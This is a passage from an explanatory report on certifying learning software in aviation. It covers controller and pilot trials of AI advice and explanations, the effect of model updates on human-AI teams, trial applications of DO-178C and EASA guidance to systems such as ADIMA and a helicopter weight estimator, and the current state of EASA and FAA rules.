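This explanation is plausible, but the researchers split the controllers into groups after noticing a pattern in the data. With seven measures, four trials and three displays, they could make 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. They report eleven significant results, at least one of which goes against the pattern.

*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the MAHALO project's official summary in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, says that explanations should increase agreement with good advice and reduce agreement with bad advice. MAHALO did not test whether controllers would catch deliberately wrong advice, so the lower ratings could mean that the explanations had failed or that controllers understood the advice better and disagreed with it. The summary adds that advice can increase workload, because controllers have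 to compare it with their own plans.

### Explanations that controllers did not want

In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested explanations with 11 experts, mostly controller instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The participants watched a 45-second recording of traffic containing a conflict, studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would use. The proposals came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines candidate solutions and mostly keeps the best. The algorithm had not learned from data, but the experiment is still useful here because the participants could not see how it reached its solutions.

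The plain display showed only the solution. A heat map added the routes that the algorithm had found to be safe or unsafe, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step, with alternatives and the latest moment to act. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The solution was easy to understand (easy / hard conflicts) | 4.56 / 3.89 | 3.67 / 3.11 | 3.56 / 3.11 |
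| I understand why the system proposed it (easy / hard conflicts) | 4.33 / 3.44 | 4.33 / 3.44 | 4.22 / 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The explanations did not improve participants' understanding of why the algorithm had chosen a solution. Nearly all of the averages are multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from nine or eighteen people rather than all 21. The paper's separate figures for experts and students differ from these averages but also show no benefit. All eleven experts and six of the ten students preferred the plain display. Differences in confidence were not statistically significant.

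The controllers' comments suggest why the pictures did not help. Expert controllers sometimes turn several aircraft slightly so that no single flight has a long detour, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. They were unsure what the algorithm was optimizing for. It scored each solution on how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many turns were needed. A sentence listing these three criteria might have explained more than a map of every route the algorithm had considered.

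Many participants said that studying the explanations would take extra time and could distract them from other traffic, and that the fuller displays would be more useful for training. Participants also said that they doubted their own solution when the advice differed from it, and students said this most often. Someone who always accepts the software's advice over their own judgement cannot correct its mistakes. Hurter and colleagues did not measure how often participants abandoned a better solution of their own. The understanding scores were self-reported, and Endsley's analysis suggests that such scores should not carry much weight.

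### Cockpit and tower trials

The HAIKU project had completed a first round of trials for all six of its assistants by February 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. These included a test of explanations for the tower controllers' assistant, but the report gives no figures for the results.

*FOCUS* describes a trial of the project's startle assistant. Five professional pilots used the prototype in an Airbus A320 simulator, in two situations designed to startle and surprise them. The evaluation was qualitative, which suits an early prototype. With five pilots, the chance that at least one will encounter a design problem is 87% if the problem affects one pilot in three, but only 23% if it affects one in twenty.

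Testing whether the assistant speeds up recovery would take many more pilots. Researchers can't startle the same pilot twice in the same way, so they would need separate groups with and without the assistant. Suppose recovery takes 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the assistant shortens it by 5 seconds. (The standard deviation and the reduction are invented.) Researchers would then need about 63 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

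A study published in 2025 had better comparisons but only eight licensed pilots. In a virtual-reality cockpit, they used AdaptiveCoPilot, an assistant that uses a large language model to adapt its guidance to signs of the pilot's mental state. The researchers compared it with a baseline system and with randomised feedback, which was a valuable control because any extra prompt might change how a pilot works. With the adaptive assistant, the pilots spent more of their time in favourable states for memory and perception, and finished their tasks sooner. The researchers did not test whether the pilots would notice bad guidance.

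ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes tests in March 2025 of how controllers use and trust explainable AI in a simulated remote tower, from which they would manage an airport through cameras.

Developers can retrain a model after a disappointing trial. CORDIS's list of HAIKU's planned reports, *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, mentions retraining and new data collection as remedies for a model that performs badly. The retrained model may be more accurate, but the people who tested the old version have learned to work with different mistakes.

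### When a better model makes the team worse

In a hypothetical example, a controller receives 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them with storms in the area. The first version of the software is always right in clear weather but wrong in 80 of the 100 storm cases. The controller has noticed this, so she follows the advice in clear weather and solves the storm cases herself, getting 95 of them right.

The developer then installs a version that makes half as many errors. It is wrong in only 10 storm cases, but also in 30 clear-weather cases. The controller carries on as before:

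| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software errors in clear weather | 0 | 30 |
| Software errors in storms | 80 | 10 |
| Software accuracy | 92% | 96% |
| Team errors in clear weather | 0 | 30 |
| Team errors in storms | 5 | 5 |
| Team accuracy | 99.5% | 96.5% |

The software's errors fall from 80 to 40, but the team's errors rise from 5 to 35 because the controller can no longer tell when the software is likely to be wrong. Telling her about the update will not necessarily solve the problem. She will make 40 errors if she follows all the advice, and 50 if she ignores it all and still gets 95% right. To get back to five errors, she would have to find all 30 bad suggestions among the 900 she receives in clear weather, with no obvious sign of which they are.

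Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2019, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Online workers repeatedly judged whether factory products were defective. They could accept a simulated AI's recommendation or work out the answer themselves, and with practice they learned when the AI made mistakes. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate version. If the new version made mistakes where the workers did not expect them, the team's performance dropped.

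Bansal and colleagues also proposed measuring compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. On three real prediction problems, ordinary retraining did not preserve compatibility, so they added a penalty to the training objective for errors on cases the old version got right. A stronger penalty makes the new version easier to work with but can reduce its overall accuracy, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. In the storm example, a new version with 40 errors, all in cases the old version also got wrong, would be fully compatible, and the team would still make only five errors.

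In another experiment, *Watch Out for Updates* (2023), Wang and Yin varied how much an AI's explanations changed when its developer updated it. The changes did not affect how readily people adopted the AI's recommendations, but they could affect people's reported trust in it and satisfaction with it. A questionnaire after an update may therefore be a poor predictor of what users will do. Neither experiment involved pilots or controllers, who have far more experience than online workers but also more habits to unlearn.

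Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, calls for new tests with people whenever a developer makes a meaningful change to software in service, but adds that researchers still have to define "meaningful". A change in overall accuracy is the wrong criterion, since accuracy rose in the storm example despite 30 new errors. Comparing old and new answers case by case would reveal those errors before any controller encountered them.

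The frequency of updates matters too. Pilots new to glass cockpits were still adjusting after 800 hours, roughly a year's flying for many airline pilots. If a new version came out every six months and changed when the system made errors, many pilots would never become fully familiar with one version before the next arrived.

### Understanding how it reasons, or how it behaves

The pilots' associations want authorities to reject any "black box" that nobody can understand. Aerospace America reports, however, that specialists from NASA and industry told a meeting of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) that the regulations require flight crews to understand a system's behaviour, but not necessarily its internal workings. One of them, Kim Wasson of the air taxi company Joby, said that nobody can force people to understand everything about a system, so the design has to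 support what they need to do. Three of the four panellists worked for companies that develop aviation technology and have an interest in this reading.

The wording of the regulations supports them. Neogi, who was also on the panel, and her colleagues quote the US rule for large aeroplanes, which requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene as the task requires. They note that the rule is based on a traditional relationship in which the aircraft is a tool and the pilot is responsible for it.

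The experiments with controllers give little evidence that operators need to see the reasoning behind each piece of advice while they work. The explanations that Hurter and colleagues tested did not improve understanding, and those in MAHALO had no consistent effect. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did well without knowing how the AI reasoned, as long as they knew when it was likely to be wrong. The controller experiments did not include deliberately wrong advice, so they do not show whether explanations help operators catch mistakes. They also tested only a few displays, and a better explanation might have worked.

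Knowing how a system has behaved is less useful in a situation nobody has met before. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions contributed to 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Crews in that position have to reason about a failure they may never have seen.

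Some knowledge of how a system works can help pilots and controllers predict when it will perform poorly. A pilot who knows that the autopilot cannot move the rudder can predict that it will handle an engine failure badly, even if he has never seen one. For a trained system, the equivalent is knowing what information it receives and what its developers trained it to achieve. A controller who knows that her software has no weather data can expect poor advice near storms, even if she knows nothing about its weights. In Hurter and colleagues' debriefings, participants liked the heat map partly because it let them allow for bad weather, which the algorithm might not have taken into account.

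The panel's reading is therefore more practical, provided that "behaviour" includes the system's inputs, its objective, its current mode and the conditions in which it tends to fail. Developers can teach most of this before a flight, when people have time to learn it. None of these experiments compared such training with explanations shown during the task, although both would be fairly easy to test.

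### Errors too rare to catch in an experiment

Supervision of a good system is difficult to study because the system makes few mistakes. The 32 controllers in the MAHALO analysis completed 18 runs each, or 576 in total. If one proposal in a hundred had been wrong, the experiment would have produced about six errors, or two for each display, which is too few to compare explanations.

Researchers can add more errors, but people who see wrong advice every few minutes will stop trusting the advice and check everything, whereas an airline pilot might see none for months. A more realistic experiment would give each controller many hours of good advice and then one serious error. This would require a large group because each controller would provide only one result. If 20 controllers took part and all caught the error, the true proportion who would miss it could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

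Short exposure causes a similar problem. The MAHALO controllers worked in sessions of about three hours. They may have rejected unfamiliar advice that they would have come to like, or checked carefully because the software was new. Amalberti and Wilbaux warned that pilots in glass cockpits began taking shortcuts only after hundreds of hours. The simulators also left out much of controllers' other work. Controllers in MAHALO sent instructions to pilots by data link instead of radio, and Hurter and colleagues asked participants to solve one conflict at a time. With a full sector and several pilots calling, controllers would have less time to read an explanation or question bad advice.

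Almost no studies have tested how operators supervise advice from a system that keeps learning during use. The models in MAHALO had stopped learning before the main experiment began, and the pilots who flew the F-15 and F/A-18 with adaptive flight controls mainly rated how the aircraft handled. If the software learns from each air traffic controller, 30 controllers will soon be using 30 different systems, and an average result may describe none of them. Researchers could record the changes from one learning run and replay them for every participant. This would make the results comparable, but the software would no longer adapt to the person using it.

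## Trial applications of certification standards

Engineers can also try out the standards by attempting to produce the evidence that an authority would want for a real or realistic system. Such a trial needs no pilots and often no aircraft, and it shows the steps for which a developer of self-learning software has no evidence.

### An adaptive controller and DO-178C

NASA's Langley Research Center and Honeywell carried out one such trial for the FAA, though it does not represent FAA policy. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) considered whether an adaptive controller could meet each objective of DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software.

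Wilkinson and colleagues worked from a block diagram of a controller, which they did not build. The controller compares the aircraft's response with a model's prediction and calculates new parameters, which take effect only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. They chose this type because engineers can represent it in a computer model and analyse it automatically. They left out programs that rewrite their own code or evolve by random mutation because these looked extremely difficult to model. Their findings therefore concern one of the easier kinds of learning system to model.

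Some objectives are no harder to meet than usual. The controller's code stays the same in flight, so engineers can compile and load it in the ordinary way. The parameters are harder to test because each can take any value in its range, and nobody can test every value. A tester also needs to know the right answer before running a test, but that answer depends on what the controller has already learned.

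| DO-178C objective | Can the controller meet it? | Reason | Proposed answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the program and load it on the aircraft's computer | Yes, as usual | The code does not change | Ordinary practice |
| Trace requirements down to code, and code back up | With difficulty | Behaviour depends on operating history, so reviewers cannot easily rule out unintended functions | Formal proof that safety properties survive each step |
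| Show by test that the program meets its requirements | Probably not by testing alone | Tests cannot cover every learned value, and expected results are hard to predict | More analysis, simulation and proof |
| Show that the tests exercised the code's structure | Yes, but this is not enough | Complete coverage of the code leaves most learned values untried | None known for measuring coverage of learned values |

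Wilkinson and colleagues describe their full table as incomplete, because they ran out of resources before they could settle every objective.

A controller with one learned gain and a cap on it illustrates the last row. One or two lines of code add a small amount to the gain and set it to the cap if the result is too high. Two tests, one on each side of the cap, run every statement and both outcomes of the decision. A coverage tool then reports 100%, although the tests tried only two values of the gain.

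Testers of conventional software divide large ranges of values into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and test a few values from each. Wilkinson and colleagues want something similar for learned values but know of no technique for it. In the one-variable aircraft model used earlier for stability proofs, *a* measures how fast a disturbance grows if nothing corrects it. With *a* = 2 and a delay of a tenth of a second, any fixed total gain between 2 and about 14.5 keeps the aircraft stable, so these gains could form one class. If damage raises *a* to 8, the stable range shrinks to between 8 and about 11, and a gain of 5 is no longer safe. The designers installed a learning controller because they could not know *a* in advance.

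Rockwell Collins and SIFT's *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* covers a wider range of software, including programs that would take over decisions from pilots. It identifies the same obstacle, that certification assumes someone can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. The study sorts the algorithms into types and identifies the gaps for each. This fits the experience of Honeywell's engineers, who found it infeasible to assess adaptive systems in general and had to pick one.

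### Safety properties before software

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that software assurance alone cannot make an adaptive controller safe. They recommend that developers first build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and derive limits on the learning from it. Only then should they apply DO-178C, to check that the software respects those limits. For their example controller they set five safety objectives:

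- prove during development that the learning is stable and settles;
- check in flight that it still does, and recover if it does not;
- let the adaptive part control the aircraft only when appropriate;
- switch it on and off without dangerous jolts;
- stop it from adapting to noise, or drifting when the signals contain nothing useful.

The X-15's controller had already shown why adapting to noise is a problem.

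Recovering in flight requires a fallback. If the learned parameter only improves efficiency, the software can return to a fixed value in the middle of the permitted range, provided the jump is safe. But the strongest reason to use an adaptive controller is that it may be the only thing that can keep a badly damaged aircraft flying. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may then be unable to set limits on the parameters or provide a backup. Their safeguards are therefore weakest in this situation, and the safety case rests entirely on analysis done beforehand.

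Wilkinson and colleagues believe their approach needs no major change to the regulatory framework. They are probably right about the rules, since DO-178C and its supplements already accept formal proof in place of some tests. The methods were less ready, because nobody could divide learned values into classes or measure how many of them a test programme had covered, and some of the modelling tools were missing. The team recommended trying the whole approach on an actual controller, including flight tests.

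### ADIMA and the cabin lights

With a frozen network, engineers at least know the final parameters before the flight. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an early example in which a network estimated the fuel in an aircraft's tanks from sensor readings. Its estimates agreed well with the test data, but the engineers still had to show that its output could not jump between the tested points, which they did mathematically.

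*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies two newer approaches to certification to ADIMA, a small learned system that identifies the equipment plugged into a shared aircraft computer, so that nobody has to configure each connection by hand. As a proof of concept, ADIMA recognises coloured LEDs. It measures the voltage across a light at several currents and passes the resulting curve to two networks. The first, an autoencoder, compresses the curve into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds curves poorly if they are unlike those in its training data, so a large error indicates that the device may not be an LED. If the error is acceptable, the second network classifies the type of light.

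The safety assessment graded the possible mistakes very differently:

| Mistake | Consequence | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong colour of light | Inconvenience | No safety effect |
| Healthy light reported as broken | Early maintenance | Minor |
| Broken light reported as healthy | A light stays dark without anyone knowing | Major |
| Another device treated as a light | Possible fire | Catastrophic |

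The autoencoder is meant to catch the last mistake, so fire protection depends partly on a trained network and on how large an error engineers decide to accept. For emergency lighting, which has to meet DAL A, Luettig and colleagues concluded that parts of the system need backups of a different design so that one fault cannot disable them all.

ADIMA's developers report that they followed the development process in EASA's draft guidance for machine learning (its "concept paper") and met key objectives. Many other objectives did not apply, which they attribute to "the human-centric design". They probably mean that many of EASA's objectives concern people working with an AI system, whereas ADIMA identifies the lights by itself at start-up. An objective that does not apply provides no evidence about safety, so counting inapplicable objectives together with those met would make the assessment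 look more thorough than it was.

The second approach was the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. A developer has to argue for three properties:

- *Intent*: the written description of the system's behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want.
- *Correctness*: the system behaves as described under foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

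The developer breaks each argument into smaller claims until every claim rests on something concrete, such as a test result. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and Luettig and colleagues found several in the machine learning they had used. Their open questions include how to validate requirements expressed as data, how much verification is enough and how to limit unintended behaviour.

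Innocuity is particularly difficult to apply to a network, which has no separate unwanted part that an engineer could find and delete. These doubts arose in a comparatively easy case, since a voltage curve is far simpler than a photograph.

### Estimating a helicopter's weight

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their weight, so crews add up the weights of the empty aircraft, people, fuel and cargo, using cautious values. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken twice a second over 25 time steps. It was trained on data that Airbus collected from helicopters in service. The team assumed that a safety assessment would require DAL C.

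Nobody can write a formula for the right answer, so the team set statistical requirements:

| Requirement | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, as a share of maximum takeoff weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Upper 99% confidence limit on the average error | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Lower 99% confidence limit on the variation explained | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |
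| Installed network gives exactly the trained network's answers on the test data | Identical to the last bit | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |

The one configuration that failed used a processor instruction that multiplies and adds in a single step, which changes the rounding. Forcing the compiler to follow strict arithmetic rules fixed the problem.

DO-178C starts from high-level software requirements, and it was unclear how the statistical requirements should fit into it. Valot and colleagues use the statistical requirements as the high-level requirements. They treat the network's arithmetic as a design to be coded, and its weights as a data file that engineers manage separately from the code. Most of the remaining work is ordinary software engineering. Airbus could also retrain the network without changing its code, but it would have to repeat the performance tests.

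This solution is practical, but the gap in the trace remains because only a test on 2,110 samples links the weights to the accuracy requirement.

The team also changed the network to make it easier to verify. Some of its units had no upper limit on their output, so the team replaced them with units whose output is always between 0 and 1. Interval bounds, the simplest kind of proof, were then enough to show that no calculation could exceed its permitted range. The change can reduce accuracy, in which case the network needs more training.

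#### Checking the sample size

To estimate the average error to within 5% of its value with 99% confidence, Valot and colleagues use the formula

*n* > (2.576 × *σ* / (0.05 × average error))²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors. They report *σ* = 0.05 and a minimum of 1,811 samples, which their 2,110 exceed. But putting 0.05 and the average error of 0.019 into the formula gives about 18,400. The two figures probably use different scales, one a fraction of the maximum weight and the other a fraction of the range between the empty and maximum weights. The narrow confidence limits in the table support this explanation. The result is therefore probably sound, but an assessor would have to ask, because a mistake here would mean that the team had about a ninth of the data it needed. The 2,110 samples would also count for less if many of them came from the same few helicopters.

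The requirements leave out two things that matter for a warning system. First, they treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, although underestimating the weight is normally more dangerous. On a 10-tonne helicopter, a 1.9% error is 190 kg. Second, the specification limits the output to the range between the operational empty weight and the maximum takeoff weight, so the estimator can never report that a helicopter is overloaded. That may not matter for some uses, but an overload warning built on this estimator would be useless even though the network had passed every test in the table.

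The complete system also needs software that recognises inputs unlike the training data. Valot and colleagues left this software out because it learns without labelled examples, and the industry standard they followed did not cover that kind of learning. They describe their results as a good starting point for certification.

### Runway signs and runways

Other developers have worked on cameras that help pilots navigate airports. A network that reads airport signs could display them to the pilot, warn or brake when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, or supply data to an aircraft that taxis by itself. According to *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), the last use could require DAL B or even DAL A. The system's developers first reported that a version of it complied with DAL D and then upgraded it to DAL C.

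The DAL C claim rests partly on methods specific to machine learning and partly on architectural mitigation, which means arranging the rest of the system to limit the harm from a network's mistakes. This is sensible engineering, but the claim applies only to the whole system, so another developer could not move the network to a different system and keep the claim.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector with a similar target of DAL C and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Outside contractors label the runway images, and someone checks a random sample from each batch. If a check of 300 labels finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, and showing a lower rate would require a larger sample.

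The developers also train the network on every runway it will encounter in operation. Engineers usually try to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a general pattern, but the developers consider it healthy here. This is reasonable if the aircraft uses a known list of runways. The safety argument then depends on that list, so adding a destination means collecting new images and probably retraining.

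### From a safety target to an error rate

A detector's developers need to know how many mistakes the network may make. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works this out for an aircraft that watches for "No Entry" signs while taxiing and alerts the crew. The calculation has five steps:

1. The pilot is already looking for the signs, so losing the alert is only a minor failure. The target is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
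2. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, gives the sign detector a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
3. An average flight passes two signs, so the budget for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴.
4. The detector takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if it appears in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more images.
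5. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, *m*) *p*^*m* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *m*) for *m* from 7 to 12. C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* images from 12.

The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai requires the network to miss no more than one image in ten (*p* = 0.1), which gives a sum of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

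The arithmetic is easy to check, but people chose most of the numbers that go into it:

| Input | Value | Judgement behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Minor | Pilots will normally see the sign themselves |
| Detector's budget | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight | How much of the risk to leave for other components |
| Signs per flight | 2 | What a typical airport and route look like |
| Pilot's reaction time | 3 seconds | How quickly crews respond to an alert |
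| Confirmation rule | 6 images out of 12 | How to balance missed signs against false alerts |
| Permitted miss rate | 0.1 instead of 0.124 | How much margin to keep |

The accuracy required of the network depends heavily on the pilot's reaction time. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react and needs another 20 to stop. The detector has to start recognising the sign at 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images. If the pilot takes four seconds, only about 3.5 metres remain, enough for two images at the same rate. Under the same rule of confirming a sign seen in half the images, the network could then miss only about 1.4% of images instead of 12.4%, a limit almost nine times stricter.

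If an assessor graded the failure's severity as major, the target would become a hundred times stricter, but the permitted miss rate would only fall from about 12% to 6%. Most of the safety in the calculation comes from combining 12 images that are assumed to be independent, so the result depends heavily on whether they are.

#### When the images are not independent

The 12 images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. They all show the same sign from nearly the same place within about a second. Suppose one sign in a thousand is so dirty that the network misses it in 90% of images. The network could still have an average miss rate of 10%, but it would almost always fail to confirm a dirty sign. These signs alone would cause a failure rate of about 10⁻³, five times the budget.

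Pai defends assuming independence to set the requirement, though not to verify it, on the grounds that random mistakes lie somewhere between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so a requirement based on them is a reasonable minimum. But a network can meet the 10% requirement and still exceed the budget, as in the example of the dirty signs. Pai also requires developers to test the complete detector on realistic sequences of images. If they rely on testing alone, they will need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to demonstrate a miss rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. The 10% figure is a useful goal for the network's designers, who can discard a network that fails to meet it, but the 15,000 approaches would be stronger evidence that the detector meets the budget.

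The calculation also leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. A detector could meet the budget for missed signs by reporting a sign in every image.

### Who decides whether an objective is met

In these trials, researchers or developers usually chose the system, interpreted the objectives and judged their own results, whereas in a real certification an authority decides whether the evidence is good enough. Christensen and colleagues write that compatibility with conventional assurance has been demonstrated up to DAL C for some applications, and cite the runway sign classifier. The classifier's developers have shown how they would meet the objectives, but no authority has approved it on that basis.

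Developers' reports of gaps are more convincing than their reports of success, because developers have little reason to invent a gap. Honeywell's engineers, for example, could find no way to measure coverage of learned values, and other engineers could take that as a real problem. Claims of success depend more on interpretation. The helicopter team proposes using an average error as a high-level software requirement, which an assessor might accept or might reject in favor of a limit for each takeoff.

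Most of the experience also comes from less critical applications. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI in aerospace and classified only three applications as hazardous. Christensen and colleagues consider standard verification methods insufficient above DAL C. Success with a sign reader is therefore little reason to expect the same methods to work for a flight controller, where the permitted failure rate may be ten thousand times lower and a pilot may have no time to step in.

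An independent check can find mistakes even when no authority is involved. The fault tree in Pai's calculation comes from an earlier safety assessment of the same braking system. That assessment treated a missing alert as a breakdown of the alerting system, but an alert can also be missing when everything is working and the network does not detect the sign. The assessment also allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and required five detections for confirmation. Under the formula for independent images, these values give a failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget for each sign.

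Luettig and colleagues have published ADIMA's requirements, code, data and safety arguments, so a second team could grade every objective without seeing the first team's grades. The number of disagreements would indicate how much a finding of "met" depends on who makes it.

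## What regulators accept, and the position of systems that keep learning

By early October 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had finished writing rules for self-learning software. Both still accept applications, because their existing safety rules cover any aircraft system and they can agree on extra terms with a developer whose design is new. EASA has published guidance and proposed rules. The FAA has published a strategy and works out the details project by project.

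EASA (2026) described the state of its work to a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. In the same month, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments on its proposed rules. The main documents differ greatly in legal force:

| Document | What it is | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) | European law on AI in general | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in |
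| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024; not binding |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Published November 2025; comments closed March 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Published June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Published 2024; not a rule |
| FAA issue paper for Collins Aerospace | Agreed method for one function | Approved |
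| ED-324/ARP6983 | Joint industry standard | In preparation in 2025; publication unconfirmed |

### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share decisions with people. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, sets out the sub-levels. The examples below apply the definitions to the HAIKU prototypes and are not official classifications.

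| Level | Division of work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The software processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | |
| 1A | It adds to what a person perceives | FOCUS, which highlights an instrument |
| 1B | It helps a person choose | COMBI, which proposes airports |
| 2A | It acts automatically to help a person reach their goal, and the person can override it | ISA, whose sequence takes effect unless the controller objects |
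| 2B | It acts automatically towards a goal it shares with a person, who can override it | |
| 3A | It has full authority, and a remote person steps in when alerted | |
| 3B | It has full authority and no person is involved | |

EASA handles danger separately from the AI level, through the development assurance level (DAL). A Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice close to the ground could cause an accident, while a Level 3 system that adjusts the cabin lights could not. The AI level also does not indicate whether the system keeps learning, since a frozen network could fly an aircraft at Level 3 and a Level 1 assistant could adjust itself after every flight.

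### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) groups its objectives into four building blocks. The developer starts with a trustworthiness analysis, which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. AI assurance covers how the developer built the model, and human factors covers how people will work with it. Safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain or test the model. Every applicant does the whole trustworthiness analysis, but the depth of the other three blocks depends on the application.

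Learning assurance is the main part of AI assurance. Its purpose is to give adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the model performs as required on inputs it has not met before. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds another V for the data and the learning, which makes a W. The objectives that Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe fit into it roughly as follows:

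1. The team takes the requirements for the trained component, defines its operational design domain (ODD), and states what the data must contain and how accurate the labels must be.
2. It collects and labels the data, separates the training, validation and test sets, and checks them for gaps and mistakes.
3. It chooses the type of model, the performance measures and the training tools. If it wants to rely on the tools as evidence, it must qualify them, which means showing that they can be trusted for that purpose.
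4. It trains the model on the ground.
5. It tests the trained model on independent data, puts a number on how well the model generalises, and tries noisy and unusual inputs. This completes the first V.
6. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not made it worse.
7. It tests the installed model and integrates it with the rest of the system.
8. It checks independently that the data and training were sound, and compares the results with the requirements from step 1.

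Step 5 is the hardest to meet, because EASA's research project found statistical bounds inconclusive for deep networks. A system that keeps learning stops fitting the process at step 4. Its controller would collect new data and retrain itself in flight, repeating steps 2 to 4 with nobody to check the data or test the result before the controller used it.

EASA has also limited what it will accept at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that trained components may not be graded DAL A or B, and that developers must train them offline by supervised learning. A component does not get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

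#### Credit for making flying safer

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 03 would allow a system's assurance level to be reduced by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall and an EASA board agrees. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and it could not take the level below a set floor.

This is a significant change, because certification has traditionally considered only the harm a failure might do. A camera-based aircraft detector would be an obvious candidate. Suppose, using invented figures, that pilots alone spot 60% of conflicting aircraft in time, and a detector catches half of those they miss. Together they catch 80%. But if pilots come to rely on the detector and spot only 20% themselves, the total falls back to 60%, the same as without the detector. The developer would therefore need evidence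 of how pilots behave after months with the detector, which is difficult to get before the system enters service. The draft allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to build up experience. These could show what the detector sees, but not how pilots will come to rely on it if they do not receive its alerts.

### What EASA asks about people

The human-factors chapter of Issue 02 covers explanations for users, human-AI teaming, interface style, and error and failure management. EASA distinguishes explanations for users from explanations for engineers, assessors and accident investigators. A pilot needs relevant information at the right moment and in a usable amount, whereas an investigator may need a detailed technical account. EASA also asks for data recording so that the developer can monitor safety in service and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

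EASA's September 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It states that the role must include workable alerts, training, override and recovery, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It would have been useful to ask the same question about Boeing's assumptions for the 737 MAX.

A developer can build an explanation display and record the objectives on explanation as met, but the displays tried on air traffic controllers did not improve their understanding. An assessor would learn more from a trial that includes wrong advice and measures how often users catch it.

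EASA's objectives also cover ethics. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list objectives on emotional attachment to the software, personal data, unfair bias, gaps in competence and loss of skill. Loss of skill is also a safety problem wherever the pilot must take over if the system fails.

The September paper also addresses AI tools that organisations use on the ground. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. Otherwise, the developer should qualify it to a level that matches the risk. This is sensible, but it relies on the checker to catch the errors of an unqualified tool. AVweb mentions one such tool, Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification work. An engineer who has found no mistake in its last 500 answers may not check the next one as independently as the rule requires.

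### From guidance to rules

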